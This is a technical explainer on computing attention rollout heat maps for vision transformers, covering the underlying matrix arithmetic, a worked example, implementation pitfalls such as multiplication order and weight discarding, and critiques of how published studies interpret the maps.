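# Attention rollout for vision transformers: computing the maps, testing them, and handling corner attention

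## Vision transformers, attention and the problem rollout addresses

Attention rollout estimates how much each part of an image contributed to the vector that a vision transformer uses to classify the image. A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small squares, turns each square into a vector, and mixes the vectors over a series of layers before assigning a class. In every layer, it computes tables of attention weights, which determine how much each vector draws on each of the others. Rollout multiplies these tables together from the first layer to the last and turns the result into a heat map over the image, where brighter squares have larger estimated contributions. Other tests are needed to determine whether the model's answer depends on those squares.

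### From image to tokens

Transformers came from language processing, where the input is a sequence of words or word fragments. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the same network to images with as few changes as possible. They divided an image of H by W pixels into N = HW/P² square patches, each P pixels wide. With the common settings of 224 by 224 pixels and 16-pixel patches, the grid is 14 by 14 and N is 196.

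A 16 × 16 pixel patch of a colour image holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The network flattens them into a vector and multiplies it by a matrix learned in training to produce the patch's token. (In ViT-Base, the smallest of the three original models, a token also happens to have 768 entries.) Purdue University's *Notebook 4*, a set of teaching notes, works through this step on an 8 × 8 greyscale image. Four patches of 4 × 4 pixels become four tokens of 8 entries each, which the network then handles as it would four words.

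The network then puts a class token (CLS) in front of the 196 patch tokens. This token starts as the same learned vector for every image and contains no pixels. After the last layer, the classifier receives only the class token's vector, so anything in the image that affects the answer has to reach this token first. Rollout maps for classifiers therefore describe contributions to the class token. The class token goes through the same operations as the patch tokens, although *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that the normalisation step before attention brings the similarity between the two kinds of token close to zero.

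Attention by itself ignores the order of the tokens, so shuffling them only shuffles the outputs in the same way. The network therefore adds to each token a positional embedding, a learned vector that marks the token's place. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured the effect on a test with only a few labelled examples per class. Accuracy was 61.4% without positional embeddings, 64.2% with them, and 64.0% with a more elaborate scheme that used separate row and column codes. In the trained model, patches that are close together have similar positional embeddings, as do patches in the same row or column. The original design also gives the class token a positional embedding, whereas the Purdue notes describe a version without one. Because each patch's token holds its position as well as its content, attention can favour a place in the image regardless of what the image shows there, which matters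 for corner attention.

### What a layer does

Each layer of a vision transformer runs several attention computations in parallel, called heads. ViT-Base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and ViT-Large has 24 layers with 16 heads each.

Within a head, the network multiplies each token by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update token i, it takes the dot product of i's query with the key of every token, i itself included. It divides these scores by the square root of the vectors' length (64 in ViT-Base, which is 768 shared among 12 heads) and passes them through the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1. The head's output for token i is the sum of all the values under these weights. In matrix form, with the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of Q, K and V:

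A = softmax(QKᵀ / √64)

output = AV

A is the attention matrix. Queries and keys determine how much of one token's value passes to another. The layer concatenates the outputs of its heads and multiplies the result by another learned matrix, which mixes them.

The result does not replace the old token. The layer adds it to what the token already held, and this addition is the residual connection. A small feed-forward network then processes each token on its own, and the layer adds that result on as well. Leaving out the normalisation steps, a token z goes through

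z′ = z + attention(z)

z″ = z′ + feed-forward(z′)

The first line combines information from different places in the image and the second does not.

Residual connections carry much of the signal in a vision transformer. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, compared the size of the vector that arrives through the residual connection with the size of what the layer adds to it. The ratio was much higher in vision transformers than in a ResNet, a convolutional network that also has residual connections. In the lower half of the vision transformer, the class token travelled mostly along the residual connection while the layers heavily altered the patch tokens, and this pattern was reversed in the upper half. Following only the attention weights through the network omits the contribution of the residual connections.

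### Reading an attention matrix

With 197 tokens, each attention matrix is 197 by 197. ViT-Base produces one for each head in each layer, which makes 144 matrices. Together they hold about 5.6 million weights for a single image, too many to inspect without some form of summary.

A made-up matrix with a class token and only two patches, A and B, is enough to show how to read one:

| Token that the layer updates | weight on class token | weight on patch A | weight on patch B |
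|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Patch A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Patch B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Each row shows how much one token takes from every token. In the second row, patch B's value makes up 80% of the weight in patch A's attention output. Researchers say that A "attends to" or "looks at" B, which refers only to this weight. Each column shows how much the tokens take from one token, which is B in the last column. Rows always sum to 1, but columns can have other sums, here 0.4, 0.6 and 2.0. The average column sum is 1, so a column sum far above 1 means that most other tokens draw heavily on that token. If this happens regardless of the image content, the token is an attention sink.

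A raw attention map is the class token's row from one layer, with the class token's weight on itself removed and the remaining 196 numbers put back into the 14 by 14 grid.

### Why one layer's attention is a poor map of the image

Although the last layer's output goes to the classifier, its attention map may not show which image patches that output draws on. The weights in the last layer, layer 12, apply to tokens that have already been through eleven layers, so the token at patch A's position may no longer contain mainly information from patch A.

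Suppose the table above is the first layer of a two-layer network, and that in the second layer the class token puts 0.1 on itself, 0.8 on A and 0.1 on B. The second layer's raw map then gives A eight times the weight of B. But after the first layer, the token at A's position contains mostly information from B. Tracing the weights back through the first layer gives A a share of 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.13, and the same sum for B gives 0.76. This calculation leaves out the residual connections, through which A keeps some of its own content. If we give them the same weight as attention, as rollout does, the shares are almost equal, at 0.33 for A and 0.32 for B. The result is quite sensitive to how we treat the residual connections, but neither calculation supports the raw map's eight-to-one ratio.

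In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured how far tokens mix in BERT, a language model, using gradients to estimate how much each input word contributed to each token at each layer. A token's own word accounted for a median of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. In the last two layers, some other word was the largest contributor for 30% of tokens. They took this as a reason to doubt that an attention weight shows how much one word attends to another, because the weights link mixtures. But the mixing was far from complete. Their sentences averaged 58 tokens, so an even blend would have left each word with under 2%, and a simple learned linear map could still recover the original word from 93% of last-layer tokens.

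The evidence for images is similar, though there is more dispute about where the mixing happens. Raghu and colleagues looked at which input pixels affect the token at the centre of the grid. The influence was fairly local in the lower layers and spread over much of the image about midway through the network, still with a strong peak at the centre patch. Even in the final block, each patch token most closely resembled the input at its own position, and tokens at the edge of the image also resembled the input at other edge positions.

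Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) argue in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* that most of the mixing happens in the last layer. They kept the class token apart from the patches until layer 12 of a ViT-B/16, and the network still classified 78.61% of ImageNet validation images correctly, against 84.20% for the intact model. They also applied the classifier trained on the class token, without retraining, to single patch tokens from the last layer. It was right 75.75% of the time on average, so after the last layer nearly any patch's token holds roughly the same information as the class token. They present this as contradicting Raghu and colleagues. The contradiction may be weaker than it looks, since a token can resemble its own place in the image more than any other and still carry enough information about the whole image to classify it.

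If Ghiasi and colleagues are right, the mixing argument against last-layer attention is weaker for images than BERT suggests, because the patch tokens that the class token draws on in layer 12 still mostly represent their own locations. However, the loss of more than five points in the first experiment suggests that the earlier exchanges still contribute. *Beyond Compression* (2026), summarising earlier work, notes that large vision transformers can also develop a few tokens with unusually large vectors, which gather information about the whole image and represent their own patch less faithfully. A bright spot on such a token in a raw map is therefore not evidence about the pixels underneath.

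Another problem, unrelated to depth, is that different attention matrices can give the same output. Brunner and colleagues proved that infinitely many generally do when the number of tokens exceeds the number of entries in a head's value vectors by more than one. ViT-Base at the usual resolution easily meets this condition, with 197 tokens and 64 entries. Part of the pattern in any of its attention matrices may therefore have no effect on what the model computes. Rollout takes the weights as they are, so it has the same problem.

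Researchers still read raw attention layer by layer. The 2025 study *Clinical Application of Vision Transformers for Melanoma Classification* averaged the heads in each of a model's 24 layers, drew the maps for one sample image, and described a shift from lesion and background in the early layers to irregular pigment clusters in the deeper ones. The weights may well have shifted that way, but it is harder to conclude that the model was concentrating on those clusters, because by then their tokens also held information from elsewhere in the image.

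### Where the method came from

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, studied the problem that Brunner and colleagues had raised, using text models. Their main test model was a small six-layer transformer that predicted whether a sentence's missing verb should be singular or plural, with 96% accuracy. This task is a suitable test because the relevant word is known in advance. After "the key to the cabinets", the verb must agree with "key", and "cabinets" can only mislead the model. The raw attention weights showed some structure in the first layers but were almost uniform above the third, so the weights in the upper layers gave little indication of which word mattered.

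Attention rollout treats the network as a graph in which each layer's tokens are nodes and the attention weights are links to the layer below. If each weight is the proportion of information that passes along a link, the amount that travels along a path is the product of its weights, and the total from an input token to a later token is the sum over all paths between them. Rollout adds an identity matrix to each layer's weights to represent the residual connection, then multiplies the layers' matrices to compute all these totals at once. The paper that introduced rollout also proposes attention flow, which treats the weights as capacities of pipes and finds the largest possible flow. Both methods agreed with independent measures of word importance better than raw attention did, and flow did somewhat better than rollout. But the computation for flow grows with the fourth power of the number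 of tokens, compared with the square for rollout, which may be why rollout became more popular for images.

Within the year, Dosovitskiy and colleagues applied rollout to images in the paper that introduced the vision transformer. A two-sentence description in an appendix says that they averaged the attention weights of a ViT-L/16 across heads and multiplied the matrices of all layers. It does not mention the identity term. The method may have reached them through Mostafa Dehghani, who co-wrote the vision transformer paper and whom Abnar and Zuidema thank for comments on theirs. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded from the maps that the model attends to regions relevant for classification. They supported this with a page of randomly selected examples but no measurement. Gosthipaty and Paul (2022) later published a worked example with Keras code, including the identity term, in *Investigating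 Vision Transformer representations*.

Abnar and Zuidema themselves urged caution because rollout rests on many simplifying assumptions. The largest is that information combines linearly, in proportion to the attention weights. Rollout does not use the values, which hold what a token passes on, or the feed-forward step. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses words such as "influence" only for what the rollout matrix encodes, not for the exact path of the vectors through the network.

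### What people use the maps for

Rollout is most often used to check whether a classifier relies on a sensible part of the image, and many examples come from medicine. In 2026, *Artificial intelligence-integrated multimodal retinal imaging for early detection and risk stratification* reported rollout maps for a large vision transformer that sorts photographs of the retina into four diagnostic classes. For one class, the maps were bright along small arteries, at the points where arteries cross veins, and at the margin of the optic disc. Two senior retinal specialists judged the patterns clinically plausible in the correctly classified cases. In one of the classes, the misclassified cases had diffuse maps without the usual concentration around the optic disc. These results are encouraging, but a specialist can only judge whether a map marks what a doctor would look at, and the model might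 base its answer on something else.

*Revisiting 2D Foundation Models for Scalable 3D Medical Image Classification* (2025) compared rollout with versions that weight attention by the gradient of the predicted class. All of them highlighted a widened pancreatic duct, an important secondary sign of pancreatic cancer, but plain rollout gave noisier and more diffuse maps. One reason is that rollout doesn't take the class into account. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, it gives the same map whether one wants to explain the score for "cat" or "dog".

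Rollout maps can also be used in training. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) computed rollout in a form that lets gradients pass through it, and fine-tuned a vision transformer so that its maps moved closer to human attention. The paper used rollout instead of last-layer attention because a single layer might misrepresent the cumulative flow to the class token. When the map is a training target, the assumptions behind rollout affect the network as well as the picture. A map closer to human attention need not mean that the model has come to depend on the regions people look at.

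## Computing an attention rollout step by step

Rollout uses only the attention matrices from one ordinary forward pass of an image through the network, and combines them with matrix arithmetic. The numbers below are for ViT-Base at 224 by 224 pixels, which has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and 197 tokens.

### From stored matrices to a heat map

A program first has to store every layer's attention matrices, taken after the softmax. Libraries normally discard them once a layer has finished, so programmers attach a hook, a small function that runs whenever a chosen part of the network produces its output. *An interpretable vision transformer framework for automated brain tumor classification* (2026), which draws rollout maps over MRI scans, puts a hook on the attention module of every layer. Many recent libraries compute attention with fused routines that never write out the full matrix, so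 the user has to switch to a slower routine first. In PyHealth, a code library for medical prediction models, the rollout calculation uses no gradients, but the hooks require gradient tracking, and the call fails if the user has turned tracking off.

The next step is to average the heads. If H₁ to H₁₂ are the attention matrices of the twelve heads in one layer, then

W = (H₁ + H₂ + … + H₁₂) / 12

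Each row of a head's matrix sums to 1, so each row of W does too. W says nothing about the residual connection. To represent it, rollout mixes W with the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

From here on, A means this adjusted matrix, not a single head's attention matrix. In A, half of each token's content comes from the token itself, and the other half is divided according to the averaged attention. Changing these proportions or combining the heads differently gives different maps.

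The program then multiplies the adjusted matrices, starting with the first layer and placing each later layer on the left:

R₁ = A₁

R_l = A_l R_(l−1)

R = A₁₂ A₁₁ … A₂ A₁

The result R is again 197 by 197. The entry in row i and column j is the estimated contribution of input token j to token i after the last layer (*Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability*, 2026). Because the rows of every A sum to 1, the rows of R do too, so checking the row sums is a convenient way to test the code.

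Only the class token's row matters for a classifier. As with a raw attention map, the program drops the first entry, which belongs to the class token itself, and the entries of any other added tokens. It divides the remaining 196 numbers by their sum to get each patch's share. It then places the shares in the 14 by 14 grid in the order the network cut up the image, usually row by row from the top left.

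This procedure does not fit some networks, such as Swin, a vision transformer that computes attention within small windows and classifies from an average over all positions. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that Swin has no class token whose row one could take, and that its windowed attention matrices do not define a path from every token to every other.

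For display, *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* enlarges the grid to 224 by 224 pixels by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values, and then rescales the values so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The brain tumour paper rescales first and enlarges afterwards, then lays the colours over the scan at 45% opacity. The smooth contours in both come from the interpolation. Rollout gives one number per 16 by 16 pixel patch, so the enlarged map contains no finer information.

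### A worked example with four tokens

This example uses a network with two layers and four tokens: the class token (CLS) and three patches, a, b and d. The table gives the averaged attention W in the first layer and the adjusted matrix A computed from it. The four numbers in each cell are the weights on CLS, a, b and d, in that order.

| Token that layer 1 updates | row of W | row of A = 0.5W + 0.5I |
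|---|---|---|
| CLS | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
| a | 0, 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 0, 0.6, 0, 0.4 |
| b | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| d | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |

In the first layer, patch a attends mostly to patch d, while b and d each attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the class token's row of W is (0, 0.8, 0.2, 0), so its row of A is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0). The other rows of layer 2 do not matter here.

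To get the class token's row of R, we take the four rows of A₁ and add them up with the weights 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0:

0.5 × (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) = (0.35, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05)

0.4 × (0, 0.6, 0, 0.4) = (0, 0.24, 0, 0.16)

0.1 × (0, 0, 1, 0) = (0, 0, 0.1, 0)

0 × (0, 0, 0, 1) = (0, 0, 0, 0)

The sum is (0.35, 0.29, 0.15, 0.21). Dropping the class token's own 0.35 and dividing the rest by 0.65 gives 45% for a, 23% for b and 32% for d.

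The raw attention of the last layer assigns 80% to a, 20% to b and nothing to d. But the token at a's position already contained much of d's information, because a had attended mostly to d one layer earlier. Rollout recovers this indirect contribution. *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* (2026) gives the same reason for not relying on a single layer in real vision transformers.

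Scaling the values for display can make a patch's contribution look negligible when it isn't. In this example, setting the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1 gives a 1, d 0.43 and b 0. The darkest colour marks only the lowest value in that image, so b appears darkest although it holds nearly a quarter of the total.

### Where the formula comes from

Abnar and Zuidema derive A from the way a layer updates its tokens. Let V hold the tokens of one layer as its rows. If attention simply passes on the tokens themselves, in the proportions given by W, and the residual connection adds the old tokens back, the new tokens are

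V′ = V + WV = (W + I)V

The rows of W + I sum to 2. Dividing by 2 gives 0.5W + 0.5I, whose rows sum to 1, so the entries can serve as proportions. The halving only rescales the entries, but adding I to W assumes that the old token and the attention output count equally.

Several papers, including *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation*, leave out the halving and use W + I in the product. Over twelve layers, this multiplies every entry of R by 2¹² = 4,096. The factor is the same for all patches, and rescaling the map removes it, provided the rows of W sum to 1.

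Each entry of the matrix product is the sum of the weights of all paths between two tokens in the attention graph, where a path's weight is the product of its link weights. Abnar also describes this in her blog post *attention flow* (2020). In the four-token network, two paths with non-zero weight lead from the final class token down to d. One goes through the class token at the middle level and has weight 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The other goes through a and has weight 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Their sum is the 0.21 in the rollout row.

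Matrix multiplication does this sum for every pair of tokens at once, since the entry of A₂A₁ in row i and column j is

Σ_k A₂(i, k) × A₁(k, j)

with one term for every intermediate token k. Each further layer multiplies the number of paths by the number of tokens. In ViT-Base there are 197¹¹, or about 10²⁵, paths from the final class token to any one input patch. No program could list them, but eleven matrix products add them all up.

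*SkipPLUS* (2024) notes that the recursion can use any attribution method that produces a table of token-to-token contributions for each layer, not just attention weights. The quality of the result depends on how well each table describes what its layer passes on.

### The order of the product

Matrix multiplication depends on order, and published formulas do not always make the order clear. *GMAR* (2025) uses a product sign running from layer 1 to layer L, which many readers would expand as A₁A₂…A_L. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) explicitly writes the product in that order. Elsewhere in that paper, layer 1 is the one nearest the output. If the blocks are numbered the same way, the formula agrees with the recursion above, but a reader who assumes that numbering starts at the input will multiply the matrices in reverse order.

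The error is easy to miss because the reversed product's rows also sum to 1 and its heat map looks plausible. Suppose that in layer 2 of the example each patch attends only to itself. The reversed product A₁A₂ then has the class row (0.35, 0.38, 0.17, 0.10), and the shares become 58% for a, 26% for b and 15% for d, with half of d's contribution lost.

The reversed product also depends on the patch rows of the last layer's attention matrix. These rows cannot affect the network's classification, because they update only the patch tokens, which the classifier doesn't use after the last layer. Any implementation can therefore be tested by replacing these rows with other weights, which should leave the class token's row of R exactly the same.

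Code is a more reliable guide to the multiplication order than printed formulas. Towhee, a library that includes vision transformers, and PyHealth both multiply each later layer on the left. The reversed order is correct only when a program stores its matrices transposed, so that the columns sum to 1 instead of the rows. The first layer then belongs on the left, and the map is in the class token's column.

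### What the derivation leaves out

The update V + WV is a much reduced version of what a layer does. In a real layer, before the feed-forward step, token i becomes

z_i′ = z_i + Σ_h Σ_j H_h(i, j) × v_h(j) × O_h

Here H_h(i, j) is the weight head h gives to token j when it updates token i, v_h(j) is the value the head computes from token j, and O_h is the head's part of the output matrix. I have left out constant terms.

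Rollout replaces v_h(j) × O_h with z_j / 12 in every head. If that replacement were exact and the network had no normalisation or feed-forward steps, the final class token would equal 4,096 times the mixture of input tokens given by its rollout row. Real networks differ from this in several ways.

A token's contribution depends on its value vector and the output matrix as well as its attention weight. In the second layer of the example, a has a weight of 0.8 and b a weight of 0.2. If a's value vector had length 0.1 after multiplication by the output matrix and b's had length 2, a would add a vector of length 0.08 and b one of length 0.4, although a has four times the weight. The contributions of two patches can also cancel if their vectors point in opposite directions. Chefer and colleagues object that rollout cannot separate contributions for and against a decision, and may therefore give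 high scores to tokens whose effects should have cancelled out.

Averaging the heads treats them as interchangeable. Multiplying the averaged matrices of two layers gives an equally weighted average over all 144 pairings of a head in the upper layer with one in the lower layer. In the network, a head may depend heavily on the output of one earlier head and very little on the others. As a partial remedy for studying a single head, Abnar and Zuidema suggest using that head's matrix alone in its layer and combined heads in all layers below. They advise against following one head number through the network, because the layers mix the heads' outputs. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, acknowledge this mixing but report that heads in practice tend to keep their tasks from layer to layer, and that following them separately gave interpretable results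 on language tasks.

Rollout also leaves out normalisation. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) writes the attention step as an operation on normalised tokens, whereas the residual connection carries the unnormalised tokens. The two parts of the sum can therefore differ greatly in size, but A gives them equal weight. Raghu and colleagues found that this difference varies with depth and between class and patch tokens.

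Leaving out the feed-forward network is easier to defend. The network processes each token separately, so it cannot move information between patch positions, and omitting it does not change the set of possible paths. But it can amplify some of the information in a token and suppress the rest, so a patch's contribution may be lost there even though rollout counts it.

Rollout also treats the attention weights as fixed numbers, although the network computes them from the image. A patch can influence the class token by changing the attention weights of other tokens, even if little of its own content reaches the class token. Chefer and colleagues criticise reducing a head to its attention scores partly because attention combines non-linearly from one layer to the next. A rollout map may still be accurate despite these omissions, but its percentages are shares of a simplified calculation. The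 walk-through *Attention Rollout Visualization* goes too far when it reads them as how much the model used each patch to infer the class.

### Cost and pseudocode

With n tokens, multiplying two full matrices takes about n³ multiplications, or 7.6 million for n = 197. If only the class token's row is needed, one can start with that row of the last layer's matrix and multiply it by each earlier layer's matrix in turn. This takes fewer multiplications, about n² per layer, or 39,000. Both methods give the same row because matrix multiplication is associative, so (A₁₂A₁₁)A₁₀ equals A₁₂(A₁₁A₁₀). The quadratic complexity that Abnar and Zuidema state for rollout matches the single-row method.

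For one image, computing only a single row makes little difference, because even the full products take far less computation than running the network. It matters more at higher resolutions. A 384 by 384 pixel image has 577 tokens, so a full product takes 192 million multiplications per layer, compared with 0.33 million for a single row. The full matrix is still useful for making maps for individual patch tokens as well as the class token.

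Memory can be the tighter limit. At four bytes per number, the 144 matrices for one image take about 22 megabytes, or 1.4 gigabytes for a batch of 64 images. Averaging the heads inside the hook reduces this by a factor of 12, but trying another way of combining them then requires running the images again.

In pseudocode, the single-row version is:

```
run the image through the network, storing H[layer][head]

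r = [1, 0, 0, ..., 0]              # all weight on the class token
for layer = 12, 11, ..., 1:
    W = mean of H[layer] over heads
    r = 0.5 * (r × W) + 0.5 * r    # same as r × A

p = r without its first entry      # drop the class token
p = p / sum(p)                     # shares of the patches
grid = reshape p to 14 × 14
picture = enlarge grid to 224 × 224
picture = (picture - min) / (max - min)
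```

The loop runs from the last layer to the first because r is on the left of each product. A version that builds the full matrix R runs from the first layer to the last and puts each new A on the left. Saving p before the last two lines keeps a record of how large the differences between patches were, which the scaled picture no longer shows.

InterpretDL, an interpretability library whose code is adapted from Abnar's, adds the identity matrix to the averaged attention and divides each row by its sum instead of multiplying by 0.5. Both methods give the same result for averaged heads, but dividing by the row sum makes each row sum to 1 even when the rows of the combined attention don't.

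### Attention flow

Attention flow, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed alongside rollout, uses the same graph but treats each weight as a capacity. The score of an input token is the largest amount that could flow between it and the final class token. The flow through a link can't exceed its capacity, and whatever enters an intermediate token must also leave it. The weight of a path is the minimum of its link weights instead of their product, because the link with the smallest capacity limits the flow along the whole path. In a deeper network, paths can share a link and must split its capacity, so the calculation needs a maximum-flow algorithm instead of a simple sum of these minimums.

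The four-token example is small enough to do by hand, since its paths to any one input token have no links in common. For d, the path through the class token can carry min(0.5, 0.1) = 0.1 and the path through a can carry min(0.4, 0.4) = 0.4, which makes 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.5 for a and 0.2 for b. Rescaled over the patches, the three methods compare as follows:

| Method | a | b | d |
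|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Attention rollout | 45% | 23% | 32% |
| Attention flow | 42% | 17% | 42% |

Flow gives a and d the same score because each could, on its own, use the full capacity of the link from the class token to a. Abnar and Zuidema saw a similar effect in text, where flow spread its weight over the most attended words without sharp distinctions among them, while rollout gave more focused patterns. Flow's wider spread may be a disadvantage in a heat map that should single out part of an image, though a sharper map is not necessarily more accurate.

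The more obvious obstacle to using attention flow is computing time, which grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens. Going from a sentence of 20 tokens to an image of 197 multiplies it by more than 9,000. Metzger and colleagues define a separate maximum-flow run for each input token, which for ViT-Base would mean 196 runs per image on a graph with about 466,000 links. When this takes too long, they suggest skipping or merging layers, or grouping neighbouring tokens. On an image, grouping tokens would make an already coarse map coarser. Chefer and colleagues tested rollout on images but left out attention flow because it was much slower.

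Running the algorithm once for all tokens would be faster, but the solution may not be unique. In the example, a and d share the 0.4 that can pass through a, and the total flow is the same however it is divided between them. Depending on which solution the algorithm finds, a's score could be anything from 0 to 0.5. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, found that such ties are frequent in practice and added a penalty term that leaves only one solution. They warn that running time grows with the number of tokens and that this type of optimisation is generally hard to parallelise, whereas rollout consists of matrix products, which graphics processors do best. They also report that their method took about as long as other attribution methods in their tests, some of which used film reviews that can be hundreds of words long. The worst-case figures may therefore overstate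 the difficulty for images, but the tests covered only text.

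## Settings that change the map

The calculation described so far averages the heads, keeps every weight and attributes half of each token's content to the residual connection. Published heat maps often use other settings, which can produce quite a different map for the same network and image.

Two common options are to combine the heads by taking their maximum or minimum, and to remove weak weights before multiplying the attention matrices. Both come from Jacob Gildenblat's article *Exploring Explainability for Vision Transformers* (2020) and its code, vit-explain. The repository had 732 stars (users' bookmarks) in April 2024, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms.

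### Combining the heads

Suppose one of a layer's twelve heads gives a patch a weight of 0.6 and the other eleven give it 0.01 each, while all twelve give a second patch 0.05. Averaging across the heads gives 0.059 for the first patch and 0.05 for the second, so they look almost equal. Taking the maximum gives the first patch twelve times the weight of the second, while taking the minimum gives the second five times the weight of the first.

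The case for taking the maximum across heads is that heads specialise, and averaging dilutes a strong signal from a single head. The minimum keeps only what all the heads have in common, which removes the stray weights of individual heads. The mean is closer to what the network does, since each layer adds up the contributions of all its heads.

Changing how the heads are combined changes the balance between attention and the residual connection. Taking the maximum across heads generally gives rows that sum to more than 1, and taking the minimum gives rows that sum to less. Programs usually add the identity matrix and then divide each row by its sum, so if the combined weights in a row sum to s, the residual share is 1/(1 + s). For the mean, s is 1 and the residual share is 50%. If the maximum gives s = 3, the share falls to 25%, and if the minimum gives s = 0.2, it rises to 83%. Part of the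 visible difference between the three maps may therefore come from the residual share rather than from which heads matter.

Komorowski, Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Explanations of Vision Transformers for Medical Imaging*, compared the mean, minimum and maximum on 300 chest X-rays, using a ViT-Base that detected COVID-19 and other lung infections. They removed parts of each image and measured how well the map's values correlated with the changes in the model's output. The mean and minimum both scored 0.11 and the maximum 0.10, with standard deviations of 0.08 to 0.09 across images. These scores are low, and even an unrelated map would average somewhat above zero because each image's score is the absolute value of a correlation.

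They chose the maximum because its maps were simpler. On a measure that counts values above a threshold, it scored 0.16, against 0.63 for the minimum and 0.93 for the mean, whose maps highlighted the entire image. But they had also discarded the lowest 99% of the weights for the maximum alone, following Gildenblat's recommendation. Removing that many weights would make almost any map simpler, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the maximum. It also isn't evidence that the maximum is more faithful to the model.

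### Discarding weak weights

A file on Hugging Face with the same option names as vit-explain shows how the discard step works. In each layer, the code combines the heads into one matrix, which for ViT-Base has 197 × 197 = 38,809 weights, and sets the lowest weights to zero, up to the chosen fraction. It then adds the identity matrix, divides each row by its sum, and multiplies the result into the product as usual. According to a comment in the code, the class token should not be dropped, but the code exempts only the class token's weight on itself, so all its weights on patches can still be set to zero.

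Discarding small attention weights makes the map crisper, because many of them together add a haze over the whole image. But these weights can be a large part of what a token receives. If 180 patches have a weight of 0.003 each, they make up 54% of the row.

In the four-token example, each layer has 16 weights. Suppose each patch attends only to itself in the second layer, and we discard 75% of the weights, or 12 per layer. The first layer keeps only the class token's weight on itself, a's weight on d, and the weights of b and d on themselves. In the second layer, the class token keeps its weight of 0.8 on a but loses its weight of 0.2 on b. As a result, a's share rises from 45% to 56%, b's falls from 23% to 0%, and d's rises from 32% to 44%.

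The cut removes the smallest weights across the whole matrix, so it affects some rows much more than others. A token that spreads its attention evenly may lose all its weights, and the code then treats it as if it had kept its old content in that layer. The cut usually leaves an attention sink's column in place, which can make the sink stand out even more. In the last layer, the patch rows have no effect on the classification, but they still help determine which of the class token's weights are kept.

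The fraction of weights discarded varies widely between programs and studies. With 197 tokens, discarding 99% leaves an average of two weights per token, 90% leaves about 20, 80% about 39, and 30% about 138. By default, *AttentionRollout* in PnPXAI, a Python library of explanation methods, discards 90% and takes the minimum over heads. Its documentation cites Abnar and Zuidema, whose method averages the heads and discards nothing. The library also multiplies each new matrix on the right, which is the reversed order if its list runs from the first layer to the last. Users can check this with the test on the last layer's patch rows, but they must first set the discard ratio to zero.

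Khodorivsko and Spigler (2024), in *Predicting Depression and Anxiety Risk in Dutch Neighborhoods from Street-View Images*, used vit-explain with a ratio of 80%. Their transformer sorted street-view images into four levels of neighbourhood risk with 43% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. They drew maps with the maximum, minimum and mean, and found them uninformative. The highlights often fell in the middle of an evenly coloured field or stretch of sky, and the maps were no clearer for the model's most certain predictions than for its least certain. Because vit-explain makes the cut in every layer before multiplying, more than a fifth of the patches can still have a value in the final map, even though the captions describe the maps as the top 20% of attention weights.

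*There is More to Attention* (2025) filters the attention maps statistically as it combines them across layers. A statistical rule can adapt to how the weights are distributed in a layer, whereas discarding a fixed fraction removes the same number of weights whether or not most of them are negligible.

### A rollout credited to another method

*Deepfake Geography* (Yerzhanuly, 2025) discarded only 30% of the attention weights and averaged across the heads. The study trained a ViT-B/16 to tell real satellite images from AI-generated ones and reached 95.11% accuracy. The paper cites Chefer and colleagues' method for its heat maps, but the reported settings suggest that it used a different one.

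The method of Chefer and colleagues propagates relevance scores back through the network from a chosen class. According to the description of their code on Ecosyste.ms, it uses gradients to average the heads, then combines the layers by rollout. Yerzhanuly names a module, `VitAttentionRollout`, with the options `discard_ratio=0.3` and `head_fusion='mean'`. The vit-explain code uses these names for rollout without gradients, and Yerzhanuly reports no target class for the maps, so he most likely computed plain rollout with a discard step.

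Yerzhanuly froze the pretrained transformer and trained only the classification layer on top, which plain rollout does not use. If the module computed plain rollout, each image's map is the same as the original network would have given before any training on satellite images. Yerzhanuly interprets bright storage tanks and pipelines in one map as sensitivity to the uniform spacing of generated images, but a plain rollout map could not show anything the classifier had learned about fakes.

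### The weight of the residual connection

Changing the equal split between attention and the residual connection can reorder the patches. In the four-token example, take A = 0.2W + 0.8I instead of 0.5W + 0.5I. The class token's row in the second layer becomes (0.8, 0.16, 0.04, 0), and its row in the product becomes (0.704, 0.166, 0.072, 0.058). After dropping the first entry and rescaling, we get:

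| Adjusted matrix A | a | b | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, without the identity term | 16% | 20% | 64% |
| 0.5W + 0.5I | 45% | 23% | 32% |
| 0.2W + 0.8I | 56% | 24% | 19% |

With a heavier residual term, b overtakes d because most of d's contribution comes through paths with two attention steps, and each step now has a smaller weight. Without the residual term, every path must take an attention step in every layer, and d ranks first by a wide margin.

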